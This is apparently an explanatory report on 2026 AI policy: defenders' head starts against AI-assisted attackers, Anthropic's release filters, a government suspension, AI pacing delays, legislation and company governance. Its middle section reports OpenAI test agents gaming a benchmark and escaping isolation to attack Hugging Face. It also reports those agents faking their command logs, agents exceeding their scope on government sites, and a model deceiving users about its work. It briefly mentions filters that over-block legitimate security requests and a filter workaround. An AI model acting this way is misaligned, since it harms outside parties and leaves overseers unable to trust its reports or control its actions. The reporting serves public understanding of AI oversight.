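Each side attempts one step a week. If a step succeeds with probability κ, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate these weekly probabilities for each AI model:

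| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (both sides) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write a repair | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the repair | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Build an attack | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Shipping a tested repair takes one more week. A defender with Mythos Preview therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks, and an attacker with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1. The same sum for each combination, leaving out the attacker's option of studying the repair, gives:

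| Who has which model | Defender ships a repair after | Attacker is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When both sides upgrade to Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks and the attacker saves more than four and a half, so the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender upgrades, the repair is released 1.5 weeks before the attack is ready.

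Landolt and colleagues' full calculation includes the attacker's second route and the slow installation of repairs. They measure losses in units of one week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, their measure of attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender uses Mythos Preview, losses fall to 9.5. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't help in the same way, because the defender then stays on the old one too.

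The laboratory chooses how long to keep the model exclusive and loses 0.05 units for each week of delay. With two flaws to repair, the best delay is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this saves the defender 3.5 units, while the laboratory loses 1.2. Landolt and colleagues also tested a case with one flaw, varying the capability estimates at random. Some head start was better than none in 95 percent of 150 trials, and the best length was typically 12 weeks.

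Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, with filters meant to keep the model's attack capabilities from the public. Defenders' head start therefore lasted until attackers could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Zhipu's open-weight model had made them available by September, about five months after the Mythos announcement.

### How far to trust the result

The capability figures come from a panel of five experts, all played by a single language model, GPT-5.1. In roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, it estimated the probabilities from published test results. If GPT-5.1 overrates how much Mythos Preview helps attackers, all five experts may do so. The 95 percent figure reflects only the differences between their answers, so it would do little to reveal a mistake they share.

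The danger of an equal start also depends on those estimates. With the panel's figures for GPT-4o, a defender would release a fix after about 35 weeks and an attacker would be ready after about 39, so the defender's extra steps do not by themselves put the attacker ahead. The attacker leads in the estimates for Mythos Preview because the panel thinks newer models have improved especially fast at building attacks.

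The model has one type of attacker, who wants to cause as much damage as possible and pays nothing to do it. Landolt and colleagues treat the resulting harm as an upper limit, since real attackers have costs. Because there is only one type of attacker, the model also doesn't represent the difference between a criminal gang that attacks at once and a spy agency that keeps a flaw secret for years.

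The new model also must not leak to the attacker during the window. Suppose each recipient independently had a 0.1 percent chance of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of at least one leak would be 5 percent with 50 recipients, 18 percent with 200 and 86 percent with 2,000. Until someone noticed it, a leak would be worse than a public release, because the attacker would have the model while most defenders still didn't. Anthropic could at least close a stolen account, since it hosts the model.

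Given Glasswing's results, the most serious gap is that the model has only one defender and at most three flaws, while Anthropic's partners and the volunteers they relied on faced thousands of flaws. If Mythos Preview had sped up the search for flaws but not the writing and testing of repairs, the defender would ship after 11.8 weeks, slightly later than an attacker still using Opus 4.6, and most of the benefit of early access would be gone. Landolt and colleagues find that the speed of writing and testing repairs affects the defender's welfare more than any other capability does. Paying people to check and repair open-source software may therefore be worth as much as a longer period of early access.

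Nobody knows how much is lost by delaying release either. Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value for this loss, 0.05, and the best window shrinks as the value rises. They warn that a laboratory may choose too short a window because it weighs its own losses from waiting. It could also choose too long a window, because its own losses don't include what users would have gained from the model in medicine, programming or other work.

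### Who got the head start

Anthropic alone decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos first to improve their security. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted at the time, acknowledged that the initial group had few members from power, water, health care, communications or hardware. The post also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced security tools.

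The choice also had commercial effects. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and got a tool that many of their competitors lacked. Anthropic had business reasons to favour some of the companies it chose on safety grounds, though this does not show that it chose badly.

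Anthropic's best defence is that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including people outside Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that an attack on a typical partner in the June group could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such organisations protects the most people per organisation given access, and a small group is easier to supervise. But a regional hospital with its own poorly maintained software gets little protection from repairs to widely used programs such as Firefox.

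OpenAI's broader programme suggests that Anthropic could have included more defenders sooner. Some security experts complained that it hadn't, because wider access would have let more researchers learn what the model could do and start using it for defence. Anthropic later widened access. From August, companies could have Mythos 5 scan their code without using the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who passed its checks. Anthropic was still deciding who qualified, though it had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work.

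### Prestige and revenue

Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. Saying a product is too powerful to sell also advertises its power, and *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed to go public during the same months. Glasswing also created customers, since once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. When Fable 5 came out, it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, although Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company argued customers would spend less per task.

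Critics made a similar accusation about GPT-2, but the evidence of danger is much stronger for Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anthropic also gave up a lot of revenue by selling its best model to about 50 organisations in April instead of to everyone.

Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results count against him, but some evidence supports him. VulnCheck points to a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic itself says that public models can already find large numbers of flaws, and that Mythos Preview is better mainly at finding the subtlest ones and at turning flaws into attacks. If so, the head start mattered most for a minority of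 difficult flaws, and defenders outside Glasswing could have found many of the others with public models.

### Filters that stop legitimate work

Fable 5 let Anthropic sell most of the new model's abilities without waiting for every system to be safe. To do this, the company set the filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filters usually reaches only harmless material.

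This margin burdens ordinary users and defenders. A security team looking for a flaw in its own software may have to settle for Opus 4.8, because its requests can look much like an attacker's. Users were already complaining before the June order that the filters blocked too much. The stricter filter stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts more routine programming. *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't give the share of harmless requests the filter blocks, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra protection is worth it. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which is a drawback for businesses with confidential records.

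For most users, the loss is small. A blocked request still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, and the testing company Vals AI rated Fable 5 only 5 percent higher overall. The loss is greater in security work, where Anthropic was withholding the new model's best skills. Verified professionals can apply for access with fewer restrictions, but that takes time and depends on Anthropic's approval.

### The government overrides a release

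The order of 12 June gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so they could have raised objections before anyone was using the model.

Anthropic argued that the weakness added almost no risk. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified some software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight models it tested, including ones from OpenAI and Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If that's right, the order protected the public from very little. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product available again, but it also says that Commerce Department researchers later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed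 that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The government's public account is much less detailed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". There is still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Researchers had found a way around the filters within days of the launch, and officials couldn't rule out a worse one. They also had reason to suspend a model that Anthropic could restore at any time rather than risk a large cyberattack that nobody could undo.

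Suppose users lose 1 unit of value for each day without Fable 5, and a serious weakness would cause 200 units of harm for each day the model stays available. If officials think there is a 1 percent chance of such a weakness, the expected harm is 2 units a day and they should suspend the model. If a few days of testing bring that chance down to 0.1 percent, the expected harm falls to 0.2 units a day and they should restore it. On this reasoning, a weekend's suspension is much easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks.

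Export controls were also a poor tool for the job. As written, the order would have left both versions available to an American criminal while taking Mythos 5 away from foreign organisations that were using it for defence. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

The order applied only to Anthropic, so rivals could keep selling their models while Anthropic's newest ones were offline. It may also have discouraged other companies from speaking openly about dangerous abilities and sharing reports of weaknesses. Anthropic had warned more loudly than its rivals about what its models could do, and a report by one of its own partners set off the shutdown.

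The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the US government dropped the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Testing before release is better for users than a recall because nobody relies on the model yet. But Anthropic made these promises while its two newest models were under the controls, and they don't bind its competitors.

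Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses. It would score each weakness on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The scale would give officials a clearer reason to act or to leave a model alone. But the companies would be writing the standard for judging their own products, so the government would need to test it independently.

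Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order met few of those conditions, but it showed that a government can stop the release of a hosted model within hours, even after the developer has decided it is safe. Washington had no similar way to recall Zhipu's open-weight model in September.

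## The decisions of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down in late 2026

Giving defenders a head start works only if the developer can keep a model under control until its release. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, began when agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused training twice and dropped a model it was about to launch, and Anthropic had put off training its next model.

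### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

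*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The agents noticed one another through a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them used the store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

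Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. They also learned to falsify their records by running one command while appearing to run another. The investigators found such fakes in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. The fakes were small, but developers rely on these records to find out what their agents have done.

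Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not investigate earlier incidents during training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

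Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. Securing the test environment better would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the agents would still try to get out. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), she called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

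The damage was small, but it affected a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI had not been deciding whether to release anything, so a regulator who inspected models only before release would have been too late to prevent the damage. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

A model can also affect the public without escaping. At the end of November, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge from models they had not released.

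### Amodei's argument for pacing

Employees of leading AI companies wrote an open letter about "pacing the frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Pacing would mean that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up, as the pacing firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Altman also called for a slowdown.

One of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR attributed much of the speedup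 to help from AI.

His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own judgement rather than a published calculation. But the attack showed that agents could organise themselves on a large scale against their developer's wishes, and Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

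Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He had thought a pause made little sense when campaigners asked for one in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe the dangerous behaviour itself. Amodei thinks that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if developers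 spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.)

This is a good argument about laboratory research, and it resembles Bostrom's view that waiting is most useful when there is an advanced system to study. It is weaker as an argument against the 2023 proposal, because those campaigners also wanted time for companies and governments to agree on rules, which did not require dangerous models to examine. Three years later, there is still no federal law on when American companies must stop training, and they have to negotiate one while AI is advancing faster. Amodei himself now says that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate.

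### OpenAI pauses training and drops GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI first halted development in July, after the Hugging Face attack became public. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stronger safeguards by citing the attack and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models.

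On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. At the Department of Education, agents found keys meant for software developers and used them to collect data that was already public. In another case, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company gave no end date and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

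Three days later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was also more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had or hadn't done (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff, 2026). She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", which means staying within the task and asking permission before going further. It sometimes turned to outside tools even when using them might be unsafe.

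The two faults make each other worse. A user who gives an agent access to their email and files needs it to stay within its instructions and to report honestly when it hasn't. If it oversteps and conceals this, the user can't repair the damage or decide to stop using the agent.

OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall that month, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Customers therefore waited perhaps four to six weeks for a better model, and they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI gave up the chance to announce a launch at its annual developer conference, which opened the day after the news came out.

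OpenAI's decision to hold the model back was probably right, but it is limited evidence that the company will put the public ahead of its profits. OpenAI had commercial reasons to delay, since a business is unlikely to keep paying for an agent that lies about its work. It was also under heavy pressure, having already disclosed two sets of incidents. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* notes that AI executives were due at the White House the next day. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held back a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

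### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

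Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that block misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had limited its employees' use of one model for similar reasons while it strengthened monitoring.

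As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. If investors had expected the delay to cost the company much, the price should have fallen. They may have thought caution was good for business because a safer company would keep its customers and avoid harsher regulation. Or they may have thought six weeks would change very little. One day's trading in a newly listed company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and other news may have affected the price.

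### Why six weeks can become three days

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. The group's model predicts that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

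Anthropic is delaying one training run. Its staff can still invent better training methods, test them on smaller models and improve the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, the company can apply what they have learned since November. It loses only the extra progress it would have made by having the new model sooner.

Delaying a new model can set research back by much less time than the delay itself lasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster. In 42 days without it, researchers would do as much work as they would in 39.6 days with it, so the delay would set them back by 2.4 days.

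The 14-day wait would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to every new frontier model, and later models may speed up research much more than the next one. If a model would double the pace of research, waiting 14 days delays progress by seven days, and doing so for two such models delays it by two weeks. The AI Futures Project predicts that 14-day waits would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

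Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain forecast, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If minor upgrades were exempt, companies could avoid much of the delay by releasing a big improvement as a series of small ones.

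However, Anthropic is doing more than delaying. Better security around the weights is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), noted that the company is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice. That move could be worth much more than the delay. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, three extra days remove less than 0.1 percent. If the additional staff raised the annual rate from 10 to 12 percent, they would remove another 2 percent in the first year, more than 20 times as much as the extra days.

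It is uncertain whether the staff Anthropic moves from capability work to alignment research will help that research. An engineer who is good at making models faster may need months to become useful in alignment, and adding people doesn't help with some problems. The transfer also slows capability work directly, provided Anthropic doesn't hire replacements or hand the work to AI.

### The cost of waiting

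Amodei takes the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and anyone who shares that expectation should count delaying AI as a serious harm.

The training delay does little harm for the same reason that it adds little safety. If the delay postpones powerful AI by three days, it also postpones most of the medical benefits by about three days. A critic can't consistently claim that the six weeks will barely affect dangerous capabilities but greatly affect useful ones, unless the two depend on very different kinds of research.

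The pause on releases has a more immediate drawback because it keeps models from people who could use them now, and that loss grows until Anthropic improves its filters. The pause also protects the public less if a competitor sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

The death toll from the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would be far higher. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6.2 million deaths. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.8 points.

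This calculation counts only people now alive. It favours a year's delay for anyone who thinks the danger is substantial and that the extra time would reduce it. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in 10,000 would reject the delay, because safety work could not lower so small a risk by 0.08 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that companies would use the year to reduce the risk. If they spent it improving products and waiting for permission to train, the delay would harm patients without making AI safer.

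### What China does in the meantime

Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. But if the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, most of that lead remains.

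Amodei wanted another year or two for safety work, but he describes an American lead over China of no more than a year. If only American companies slowed down for that long, China could catch up with or overtake them in that time. To get the time he asks for, the United States would have to slow China as well, either by agreement or by restricting its supply of chips.

Lifland thinks Amodei gives too little weight to an agreement. The AI Futures Project believes making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Under its plan, if the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

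A pause followed by talks has its own risk, because China could keep developing AI while it negotiated and the United States might find out late. But the group's plan allows for failure, and a short pause would sacrifice little to find out whether China was interested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also supports three bills endorsed by Amodei that would tighten controls on chips.

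President Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the American lead, saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China "by a lot" and meant to stay there. Wanting to stay ahead is a reason to avoid a long delay that China doesn't share, but it is a poor objection to a six-week one, because a short delay is less risky when the lead is large.

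### Outside evaluators and competition law

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed these delays on themselves and can end them when they choose. Anthropic has begun to give staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it is keeping its promises. This matters because most of what Amodei promised concerns work inside the company.

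The Hugging Face investigation shows why such access should be a legal right. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but an evaluator whom a company could not refuse would have less reason to be tactful. METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for signs of similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR suggests removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes, which would help explain why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did.

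Evaluators can report a company that trains too fast, but they can't stop its rivals from doing the same. The obvious solution is for the companies to agree on a common pace, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, because such agreements usually harm customers. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

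Legal suspicion is reasonable here too, because a joint delay might protect the public from a dangerous model but might also let three or four companies avoid the expense of competing while they keep charging for their existing products. A government could permit an agreement limited to specified safety measures, with a public record and an end date. Or it could impose the delay itself, which would also bind companies that refused to sign.

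The White House has so far preferred encouragement. Amodei says the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

### Bills in the US Congress

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, following a set procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. States could adopt stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness.

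He describes two ways to slow progress. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level of capability until their safeguards had improved enough. Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies that want to move faster a reason to invest in safety. Lifland prefers the first. He points out that judgements about which models are safe will be disputed because the science of risk assessment is immature, while a company's computing use is easier to measure. A limit on computing power would slow harmless research too, but companies under commercial pressure would find it harder to argue their way around it.

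As of 4 December, three major proposals were before Congress or in draft, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in their rules for the period before release.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
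| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with what happened in July. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation even if it was not a customer. Requiring approval before release would not, on its own, have prevented an attack that happened during a test.

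But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a far more damaging swarm. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, which his party has since won. President Trump, who has rejected a crackdown, could still veto a bill.

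### European powers and talks with China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

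The case may depend on when the law begins to apply to a model. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale in Europe but not against a more powerful one that its developer was still testing. Companies would then have an incentive to keep their riskiest work inside the laboratory, where it could still harm outsiders.

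American and European laws don't bind a developer in China that sells in neither market. At their September meeting, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control".

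A hotline could help the American and Chinese governments respond if agents escaped again and attacked computers in several countries. But an agreement to slow down would also require each government to check what the other's companies were training, which Amodei counts among the main difficulties. Outside evaluators with access to company records could provide some of the evidence, if each government were willing to let the other see the evaluators' findings.

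## Company structures meant to put the public first

A company that voluntarily slows down can later reverse that decision. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make a more lasting commitment by giving power over the business to people whose job is to protect a public mission. In theory, these people can insist on the public interest when it conflicts with profit.

### OpenAI's charity and its for-profit arm

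OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Nobody owned shares, so nobody could get rich by releasing a model early. But it depended on donors such as Elon Musk, who gave $38 million in its first years.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise more money. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own any profit beyond that, according to Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the nonprofit got anything from that investment. The economist Luigi Zingales called the limit "almost infinite". Research and product staff moved to the new arm, which could pay them in shares, but the nonprofit's board kept control.

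The board used that control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it. OpenAI's other leaders asked for examples, but the board refused, citing legal reasons, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the economist Joshua Gans quotes in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

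The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it would have had little left to govern if the staff had quit. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, says he returned because of Microsoft, which was an investor and a supplier, and because of a workforce the company couldn't replace. Employees also held shares, which gave them a financial reason to keep the company intact. The 2019 change that let OpenAI raise money therefore made its board easier to defeat. The board's silence about its reasons probably weakened its position too.

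Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". In a paper with Idan Reiter, he compares them with the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Unilever bought the brand in 2000 and agreed that these directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

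Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had guardians of this kind. The guardians failed at two of them, and the third is Anthropic. Two failures are too few to show that the idea can't work. OpenAI's directors also used their most drastic power without explaining why. They might have kept more support if they had blocked a particular model for a stated reason.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

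In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to make its nonprofit a minority shareholder with no control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. They could object because OpenAI was a charity, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

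OpenAI revised the plan. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The main conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
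- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- The company needs the nonprofit's consent to change its stated mission, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting.

The second condition is unusually strong because it bars OpenAI's directors from considering how much a release would earn when they decide whether it is safe enough. They can still weigh profit in all other decisions, including those about prices and effects on jobs.

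The committee may be reluctant to use its power. In November 2025 it consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. In 80,000 Hours' *The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, worried that the four would face immense pressure to approve a product worth billions. He wanted them to hire their own staff.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want the company to grow. It received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 1 percent, the nonprofit would lose about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charity. Nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when Fried examined the arrangement. He doubts they are more constrained than the 2023 directors were,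 and says Altman selected them.

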